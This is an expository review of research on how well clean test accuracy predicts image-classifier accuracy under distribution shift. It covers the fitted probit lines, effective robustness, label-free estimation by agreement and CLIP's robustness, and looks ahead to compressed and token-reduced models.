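# Clean accuracy as a predictor of robustness under distribution shift, and what compression and token reduction do to the relation

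## Clean accuracy, shifted accuracy and the line that relates them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a classifier trained on web photographs may be given frames from a cheap camera in the rain, or a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals may be used at a new one. Accuracy usually falls under such shifts.

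A team choosing between models typically compares their scores on a test set from the same source as the training data. A team that has to fit a model into a phone or a camera shrinks it, checks the same score again, and ships the small version if the score has held up, but the data change after deployment. *Later Is Better* (Cha, Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes this problem for one family of speed-up methods, which researchers design and test mainly on clean images even though images in the intended deployments are rarely clean.

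Judging models by clean accuracy is defensible if it predicts accuracy under shift, and for many kinds of shift it does so closely. But *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing models on shifts in data source, calls this a useful rule of thumb for choosing models and points to benchmarks where it fails. Even where the rule holds for ordinary models, it might not hold for compressed ones.

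### Two accuracies and the test sets behind them

Clean accuracy, often called in-distribution accuracy, is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Shifted accuracy, or out-of-distribution accuracy, is the share of correct answers on a test set with the same labels but differently distributed inputs. Much of the evidence on how the two relate comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes.

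The mildest kind of shifted test set is made by repeating the original data collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 this way in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took pictures uploaded in a similar period from Flickr, the photo site used for the original, gave crowd workers closely matching instructions and kept 10,000 images. The models they tested lost roughly 11 to 14 points of accuracy, far more than the sampling error of about one point for a set of that size. The loss seems to depend partly on how often the crowd workers had picked each image. When Recht and colleagues drew the most frequently picked images from the same pool, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set.

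Other test sets deliberately take their images from a different kind of source. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected ImageNet-R, which holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out drawings and paintings. The clean and shifted sets need the same labels to be comparable, so the clean counterpart of ImageNet-R is the ordinary ImageNet test set restricted to those 200 classes. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network often used as a baseline, scores 92.1% on the clean set and 36.1% on ImageNet-R.

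*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that practitioners encounter when they use a model at a new site. In Camelyon17-wilds, the model decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and the test patches come from one that contributed no training data. Earlier work suggests that differences in how laboratories stain their slides cause most of the drop in accuracy. In iWildCam2020-wilds, the model identifies which of 182 species appears in a wildlife-camera photograph. The training and test photographs come from different cameras, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Performance is usually measured by macro F1, an average over species that gives rare animals as much weight as common ones.

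All of these are natural shifts, since the images are new and nobody has altered them to make the test harder. Synthetic corruptions are made by damaging existing test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. These fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions. For example, Gaussian noise can simulate poor light, and motion blur can simulate a moving camera. Each corrupted image can be compared with its original, so any change in the model's answer between the two comes from the corruption. Researchers disagree about whether results on ImageNet-C carry over to natural shifts.

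### The scatter plot and the reference line

A single pair of scores is hard to interpret, so Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, collect many. They train a large set of models on the same distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimizer. They test each model on the clean and the shifted test sets and plot it as one point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. If a shift left accuracy unchanged, the points would lie on the diagonal. They mostly lie below it, and for many shifts they form a narrow band. Some of the models were pre-trained on other data, but "clean" still refers to the task's own data.

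Both axes show accuracy after a probit transform, which applies the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹. The transform maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so the step from 84.1% to 97.7% is as long on the axis as the step from 50% to 84.1%.

The reason for this is that accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, whereas a straight line can. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and fitted a line to the plain percentages:

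new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Their models scored between 83% and 98% on the original set, and the formula works well over that range. For a model with 40% accuracy on the original set, it predicts a shifted accuracy of −5%. A line on the probit scale cannot predict a negative accuracy, and in practice it also fits the points more closely. Some researchers use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which behaves in much the same way.

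Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of how a straight line on the probit scale could arise. Give each image a difficulty d and each classifier a skill s, and let the classifier get the image right with probability Φ(s − d). Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy on the whole set then works out as Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), and its probit accuracy is simply (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a straight-line function of skill. A second test set, with its own mean and variance, gives another straight-line function of the same skill. Eliminating s leaves

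Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + v

where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), with 1 for the clean set and 2 for the shifted one. If the shifted images are harder on average but no more varied, the slope stays at 1 and the whole line moves down.

Recht and colleagues do not claim this is the true explanation. It is useful mainly because it exposes the assumption that one number captures a classifier's skill on both sets. If a change to a network lowered its skill on shifted images more than on clean ones, its point would move below the line.

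The reference line is fitted to such points for a stated set of uncompressed models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) gathered 204 ImageNet models and fitted the line to the 78 trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, without any special measure for robustness. They fitted the line on the logit scale and converted its predictions back to percentages. A different set of models can give a different line, and the choice of set needs particular care when the model under test is compressed.

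### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues motivate their measure with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on clean data and 75% on shifted data, while the second has 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points from clean to shifted data, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking models by shifted accuracy therefore mixes up how good a model is in general with how well it copes with the shift.

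Ranking by the size of the drop has a flaw of its own. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' fit in plain percentages is

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On this line, accuracy drops by 13.6 points for a model with 60% clean accuracy and by 11.4 points for a model with 80%. The more accurate model loses less, although it has no robustness beyond what the line predicts.

Effective robustness corrects for this. Write acc₁ for clean accuracy, acc₂ for shifted accuracy, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the reference line predicts at clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

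ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model that does worse than its clean accuracy would suggest has a negative ρ. Relative robustness needs no line. It compares a modified model f′ with the model f from which it came:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A model's shifted accuracy can improve while its effective robustness stays the same. In an invented example that uses the ImageNet-V2 line above for β, a model has 70% clean accuracy and 57.5% shifted accuracy, exactly on the line. A better training recipe raises the same network to 80% and 68.6%. The 11.1-point rise in shifted accuracy is a large gain for anyone who uses the model. But the line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for any ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy, so effective robustness is still zero.

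Now suppose the team compresses the improved model and measures 79% clean and 64.5% shifted.

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Line's prediction | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 | (baseline) |
| Better recipe | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 | +11.1 against the original |
| Compressed copy | 79% | 64.5% | 67.5% | −3.0 | −4.1 against the better recipe |

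Accuracy falls by one point on the clean test and by 4.1 points on the shifted test. On the line, a one-point loss in clean accuracy ordinarily comes with a 1.1-point loss in shifted accuracy, which leaves 3.0 points unexplained. A team that looked only at the clean score could have predicted the 1.1 points but not the other 3.0.

Taori and colleagues call an intervention useful only if effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive, because effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. This happened on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test on video frames that counts a model as wrong if it misclassifies any of several near-identical neighbouring frames. The ResNet-50 variants with adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. They sat above the line because their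 clean accuracy had fallen so far, but on average they were also less accurate than a plain ResNet-50 on the shifted frames.

### Two other properties called robustness

Researchers use "robustness" to mean several things, including accuracy under shift and resistance to adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has changed very slightly to make a particular classifier misclassify them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions that don't depend on the classifier, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst small change within a fixed size limit.

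A model can be robust to adversarial examples without being unusually robust to distribution shift. Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and found it almost exactly on the same line as the other models, so adversarial training hadn't raised its accuracy on that shift above what its clean accuracy predicted. The video-frame result above suggests some overlap between the two kinds of robustness on other shifts.

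The ability to detect unfamiliar inputs is a third property. It can be confused with accuracy under shift because research on both uses the term "out-of-distribution". In the version that *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studies, the unfamiliar images show things that belong to none of the model's classes. These images have no correct label, so accuracy is undefined for them, and the system is meant to flag them.

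Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained. Detection improved with clean accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and declined slightly above that. This result does not bear directly on accuracy under shift, where the labels stay the same, but it does show that high clean accuracy does not guarantee every kind of reliability.

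### Four ways to make a model cheaper

An efficiency method cuts the memory or computation that a model needs. Four are in wide use.

**Pruning** removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little, from single weights to whole layers. Many methods then train the remaining network further to recover accuracy, but some don't.

**Distillation** trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It needs its own training run, so *LLMC+* (2025), a benchmark of compression for models that handle both images and text, contrasts it with methods that need no training.

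**Quantization** stores a network's weights, and often its intermediate results, with fewer bits, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Post-training quantization converts a trained model, while other variants simulate the coarser numbers during training so the network can adjust to them.

**Token reduction** applies to transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of H × W pixels into patches of P × P pixels and turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. These N = HW/P² vectors are the tokens, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 gives 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the class token, and the classifier uses that token's final state to make its prediction.

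Self-attention compares each token with every other in every layer, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. Token reduction shortens the sequence within the network, either by dropping the tokens that look least important (token pruning) or by combining similar ones (token merging). *Token Compression Meets Compact Vision Transformers* (2025), a survey of these techniques, also separates pruning methods that keep a fixed number of tokens from those that adapt the number to each image.

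The removal rate, r, is the number of tokens removed at each layer, and the schedule is how removal is spread over the layers. *Token Merging* (2022), which introduced the widely used method ToMe, uses the same r at every layer by default, so r = 8 in a 12-layer network removes 96 of the 196 patch tokens. ToMe can run on a trained model without changing its weights. The later layers process fewer tokens, and which ones they lose depends on the image.

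## The case that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Whether clean accuracy predicts a compressed model's accuracy under shift depends first on how well it does so for ordinary models. For many shifts, it does so very well. Researchers have fitted a line relating clean and shifted accuracy across thousands of models, and on the best-studied shifts clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy to within a point or two. Most attempts to raise a model's shifted accuracy above the line have failed on those shifts.

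### A decade of reused test sets

The evidence began with a worry about overfitting. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and some of the rise in scores might have been specific to those images. Recht and colleagues rebuilt both test sets to find out. They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

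- sampling error, which comes from the limited size of the new test set;
- an adaptivity gap, the advantage a model has on the old images because researchers tuned it on them;
- a distribution gap, which arises if the new images come from a slightly different distribution.

Sampling error is far too small to explain the losses. We can't separate the other two gaps with a single model, but a large collection of models can help. Later models follow more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had inflated the scores, gains on the old images should have carried over only partly to the new ones.

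Each point of accuracy gained on the original test set came with more than a point on the new one. Both fits in plain percentages have a slope clearly above 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a classifier built on random features, an older method, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

The ranking of the models barely changed either. The top model on the original ImageNet set came third on the new one, with the same 72.2% accuracy as the winner. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, came 64th on both. Recht and colleagues can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points, but that wouldn't change the ranking.

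Three versions of the new ImageNet set differed in how often crowd workers had to pick an image for it to be included. The average change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +2.1 points across the versions, but a straight line fits the relation between original and new accuracy well in all three. In each case, a team could have used the original scores to choose between models, although it couldn't have predicted how accurate its choice would be on the new images.

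### Attempts to leave the line

Clean accuracy might closely predict accuracy under shift among standard models only because nobody had tried to make those models more robust. The 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues gathered allow a test of this. They include 78 standard models, 86 whose makers tried to improve robustness through adversarial training, special data augmentation or changes of architecture, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set.

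The line for the standard models has an r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. On two sets of video frames, r² is 0.95 and 0.83. The looser fit is probably due to categories that match ImageNet's poorly. Most robustness interventions gave little or no effective robustness on these shifts. On ImageNet-V2, the main exceptions among models more accurate than a ResNet-50 were trained on much more data. Their gains were small, for example 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points.

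Many of these measures do work on synthetic shifts, and several models are well above the line for image corruptions or adversarial attacks. But among the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions correlates only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24), and for adversarial attacks the correlation is essentially zero (r = −0.05). So a method can raise effective robustness to a synthetic shift without raising it on ImageNet-V2.

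ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, is an exception to the claim that robustness interventions don't help. Training on heavily transformed images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this dataset. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of +5.7, so it was also more accurate on the renditions than the model it came from. The evidence that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift is strongest for shifts that resemble the original data collection, and weaker where the images look very different.

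A single line also fails to fit the relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so the fit needs two line segments.

Taori and colleagues also made models worse on purpose by training them on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the ImageNet images, and separately on subsets of 500, 250 and 125 classes. This changed clean accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

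### More than 3,000 models

These results came almost entirely from ImageNet and from neural networks. Miller and colleagues extended the evidence to more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations, counting checkpoints saved during training. Their models range from nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines to modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table gives the fits on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

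| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (images taken from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (another benchmark) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
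| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |

The satellite task, FMoW-WILDS, is the closest of these to a real deployment. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018, and the score is accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. The linear fit between clean and shifted accuracy has an R² of 0.984, which is high for a shift in both time and geography. On the wildlife-camera photographs, R² is much lower, at 0.881 for models pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the two accuracies have no precise linear relation, notably tissue slides from a new hospital and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

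R² depends on how widely the models are spread as well as on how close they lie to the line, so a high R² can still leave noticeable prediction errors. Suppose the models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.995, the typical distance from the line is √0.005 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04, or about 1.2 percentage points for a model with 80% shifted accuracy. Some of that scatter is sampling error. A compressed model that falls 3 points below such a line probably has a real deficit, but a half-point gap would be hard to tell from noise.

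Miller and colleagues then varied the training, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They changed model size, regularization and optimizer settings, tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. All these changes moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. Similar experiments on CINIC-10, simulated fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images gave the same result.

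A half-trained network, or one trained on a hundredth of the data, has much lower clean accuracy, and its accuracy under shift is lower by the amount the line predicts. So if a pruned or quantized network falls below the line on these shifts, its loss of clean accuracy alone can't be the reason.

The regularity is also much stronger than older theory would lead one to expect. Classical results limit the gap between the two accuracies by a distance d between the two distributions:

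|clean accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ d

Some models lose about 14 points on ImageNet-V2, so d must be at least 0.14 there. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, the bound allows anything from 66% to 94% under shift, while the fitted line gives about 69%.

From this pattern, Miller and colleagues conjecture that a straight line on the probit scale predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. The conjecture covers every model trained by minimizing average error on the original training data.

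A restriction like this is needed because it is easy to construct a model that breaks the rule. For example, a two-class classifier with 95% clean and 87.5% shifted accuracy lies on a probit line of slope 0.7 through the origin. If it instead answers at random on half of all inputs, its accuracies fall to 72.5% and about 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2% shifted accuracy for a model with 72.5% clean accuracy, so the altered classifier is 2.5 points above the line even though it is less accurate than the original on both tests. Miller and colleagues knew of no useful model, trained only on the original data, that departed substantially from the line on these shifts.

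If the conjecture is right, the best model for such a shift is the one with the highest clean accuracy. It also seems reasonable to expect a line on a new shift that resembles one where a line has appeared.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Recht and colleagues' toy model assumed that one number captures a classifier's skill. Miller and colleagues offer a theorem that derives the line from the data instead. It concerns a task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, distributed as

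x | y ~ N(yμ, σ²I)

The vector μ is the centre of the inputs with label +1, and −μ is the centre of those with label −1. The number σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and I is the identity matrix, which makes the noise equally strong in every direction and independent between them. The shifted distribution has the same form, with a new centre and a new noise level:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

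Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers. The factor α scales the signal from the training data, and γ scales the noise. Δ is a unit vector in a random direction, and β sets how far the centre moves in that direction. The classifier is linear, with weight vector θ, and predicts the sign of θᵀx.

The answer is correct when y·θᵀx is positive. On the original data this quantity is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

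Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

Substituting μ′ and σ′ gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the shift direction. The slope is α/γ because the shift multiplies every linear classifier's signal by α and its noise by γ, whatever its weights are. Only the cosine term can differ between two classifiers with the same clean accuracy.

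In high dimensions this term almost vanishes. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen without knowledge of it, and the cosine is typically of size 1/√d. The theorem makes this precise. If Δ is independent of θ, then for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

Miller and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000, so the slope is 0.7. A clean accuracy of 90% is 1.282 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which is a shifted accuracy of 81.5%. A clean accuracy of 95% is 1.645, which becomes 1.151, or 87.5%. Accuracy therefore rises by six points under shift when clean accuracy rises by five, so a slope below 1 on the probit scale is compatible with slopes above 1 in plain percentages. However, halving the clean error rate from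 10% to 5% cuts the shifted error rate by only about a third, from 18.5% to 12.5%.

The result requires Δ to be independent of θ. With the same numbers, and σ = 1 for illustration, independence puts the classifier with 90% clean accuracy within 0.0043 of the line on the probit scale with 95% probability, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. If an adversary who knew θ pointed Δ directly against it, the cosine would be −1 and the probit value would drop from 0.897 to 0.397, for an accuracy of about 65%. Another classifier with the same clean accuracy but weights perpendicular to Δ would stay at 81.5%. A model could also end up above the line if its pre-training data contained information about the shift.

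The theorem covers only linear classifiers, though nearest-neighbour and other nonlinear classifiers followed the same line in the simulation. The theorem's line passes through the origin of the probit plot, while the lines fitted to real data usually have a negative intercept. Miller and colleagues present this as a simple model that reproduces some of what they observed, and don't claim that it describes real images.

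Even so, the theorem also applies to pruned and quantized linear classifiers, provided nobody used the shifted data to compress them. They are still linear, and their weights are still independent of Δ. In this idealized setting, compression can lower accuracy but almost never moves a classifier off the line. If real compressed networks leave the line, the cause must be something the model omits, such as nonlinear layers or noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

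### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Fitting the line takes labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and a team with plenty of those could measure its model's accuracy directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without these labels for neural networks. They use agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, because it can be measured without labels.

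"Agreement-on-the-Line" compared hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 shifts. It measured agreement, which is how often two networks make the same prediction. Where clean and shifted accuracy fall on a line, clean and shifted agreement do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the probit slope is 0.946 for accuracy and 0.972 for agreement, and the intercepts are −0.309 and −0.274. The match is worse on CIFAR-10.2, with slopes of 0.768 and 0.839. Where the accuracy relation is weak, so is the agreement relation.

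This match has no obvious explanation and seems to be specific to neural networks. Under simulated fog, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines have different slopes and intercepts.

The simpler of two methods that Baek and colleagues build on this, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Collect several networks, and measure how often each pair agrees on clean inputs and on unlabelled shifted inputs.
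2. Fit a line to the probit-transformed agreements.
3. Put each network's clean accuracy, which does need clean labels, into that line to estimate its shifted accuracy.

For a network with 80% clean accuracy, the agreement line for ImageNet-V2 gives an estimated accuracy of Φ(0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274), or 70.7%, on that test set. The accuracy line, which needs labels, gives 68.7%. The agreement line's estimate is 2 points too high, close to the method's average error of 2.08 points on ImageNet-V2.

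ALine-D, the more elaborate method, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Write a for the slope of the agreement line. If both lines coincide, every pair of networks satisfies

mean shifted accuracy = shifted agreement + a · (mean clean accuracy − clean agreement)

with all accuracies and agreements on the probit scale and the means taken over the two networks. Each pair supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the networks' shifted accuracies. With at least three networks, least squares gives an estimate for each.

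ALine-D's average error is 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2. It rises to about 5 points on the wildlife photographs and the tissue slides, where accuracy isn't on a line. Most competing methods do worse on those two as well. An advantage of Baek and colleagues' approach is that users can anticipate larger errors by checking, without labels, whether the agreements fall on a line.

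A team doesn't need a large collection of networks either. Predictions based on checkpoints from a single training run were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

In a much broader test of the idea, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of predicting shifted accuracy without labels, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It scores each method by the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and negative if it tends to reverse them. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

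By that standard the agreement method is effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any of the other nine methods. It scores 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C (the corrupted version of CIFAR-10), 0.973 on ObjectNet and 0.859 on the satellite images, but only 0.508 on the wildlife photographs and 0.197 on ImageNet-A. It scores −0.637 on tissue slides and −0.530 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays scored on one group of patients. On those two datasets, a team that followed the predictions would tend to pick the worse models. The agreement line for tissue slides has an R² of only 0.23 in Baek and colleagues' data, so the check would have given a reason not to use the method there.

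Rank correlation does not measure the size of the errors, so a method can rank models well while overstating the accuracy of all of them. When the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models exactly as clean accuracy does, because each estimate is an increasing function of the clean score. This limits what it can add for model selection, though it does estimate how accurate the models will be. Its estimates always lie on the line, so they could not show that a particular compressed model had fallen below it.

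### A 2025 study of 326 models

Much of the evidence for the line predates the widespread use of vision transformers and models trained on web-scale data. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, including many of these newer kinds. For each model, they divided accuracy on each of five unusual image sets (ImageNet-R, sketches, stylized images, edge drawings and silhouettes) by clean accuracy, then took the geometric mean of the five ratios.

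Across all 326 models, the share of accuracy a model keeps under shift has a positive rank correlation with its clean accuracy, in line with Miller and colleagues' results. But this share rises even along the ImageNet-V2 line, where every model has zero effective robustness, so a larger share does not imply effective robustness. A positive rank correlation is also much weaker evidence of precise prediction than a linear fit with an R² of 0.99.

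Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models that differ in training or design, and several of these comparisons do not follow the overall pattern. The corruption column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy.

| Comparison | Clean accuracy | Ratio on the five image sets | Ratio under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
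| Standard → semi-supervised training | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Standard → self-supervised pre-training, then full fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Standard → vision-language models | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Standard → "A1" recipe, 600 epochs | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.06 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

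Vision-language models, which learn from captioned images, exceed the prediction from clean accuracy by the most. They are less accurate on clean images, but their ratio on the five unusual sets is 1.00. Many of these gains coincide with larger or different training data, so they don't show that the training method caused them.

The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that architecture moves models along the line. The two groups have the same average clean accuracy and similar numbers of parameters, but multiplying the averages gives roughly 44% accuracy on the unusual sets for the convolutional networks and 50% for the transformers. Hesse and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because they had less control over other differences between the groups. The shifts are also far more severe than those on which Miller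 and colleagues found the tightest fits.

The A1 recipe is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on clean accuracy. It combines a changed training objective, data augmentation and newer optimizers with very long training. Clean accuracy is almost the same as for the 19 standard models, but accuracy on the unusual image sets falls from about 41% to about 25%. Two shorter versions of the recipe show similar losses. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the recipe fits the networks too closely to the training distribution. Accuracy under corruption falls to 6% of clean accuracy, a result so extreme that the measurement is worth repeating before anyone builds on it.

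Differences of this size between training recipes could easily hide or mimic an effect of compression. If a compressed network comes from one recipe and the models behind the reference line come from another, compression may explain little of the network's distance from the line. Testing the uncompressed original on the same shifts would separate the effect of compression from that of the recipe.

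## The case that training data sets the relation

Miller and colleagues' conjecture covers only models trained on the original training data. Many models now in use are first trained on other data, often hundreds of millions of web images, and some of them lie well above the line for ImageNet models. Several groups have concluded that each source of training data has its own line, so clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift only among models with similar training data. On this view, a compressed model might be expected to stay on the original model's line, since the two normally share training data. However, most of the supporting experiments vary the training, and compression usually happens afterwards.

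### Pre-trained models on and off the line

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet, meaning they trained them further on data for a new task. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on both clean and shifted data, but they stayed on the same line. On the wildlife photographs, they formed a different line. The position of that line also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning, so training data was not the only influence.

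Miller and colleagues conjecture that training on ImageNet may help a network cope with wildlife cameras at new angles because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so that variety would be less useful for them. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Zero-shot models, which are used without fine-tuning, were off the line even for CIFAR-10.2. The ten CIFAR-10 classes also occur in ImageNet, so Miller and colleagues gave enlarged CIFAR images to ImageNet networks and restricted the answers to those classes. The results formed another line, closer to the diagonal, which means that accuracy dropped less. This may be because the networks had never trained on CIFAR-10, so training gave them no advantage on the original test set. Some drop remained, which suggests that the new images are also somewhat harder for current methods.

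### CLIP and five possible causes of its robustness

The best-known model above the ImageNet line is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021. It learned from 400 million web images paired with text. A contrastive loss trains one network to encode images and another to encode text, so that matching pairs get similar representations and mismatched pairs get different ones. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match.

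Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while Radford and colleagues' CLIP models lose about 6. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it wasn't clear what had caused the smaller drop. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, language during training, prompts at test time and the contrastive loss.

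"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" rules out training set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness, because in earlier experiments training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the effect of language, the paper uses 463,622 ImageNet training images for which the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags were recovered. One set of models was trained on the images with this text, as CLIP is, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifts, both sets followed roughly the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

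The models trained on captions were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Lines for different training sets tend to meet near chance accuracy, so a difference between them would be harder to see in weak models. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training a CLIP model on all of ImageNet with template captions that contained only the class name. It reached 76.6% accuracy and behaved like an ordinary classifier, but such captions carry no more information than labels do.

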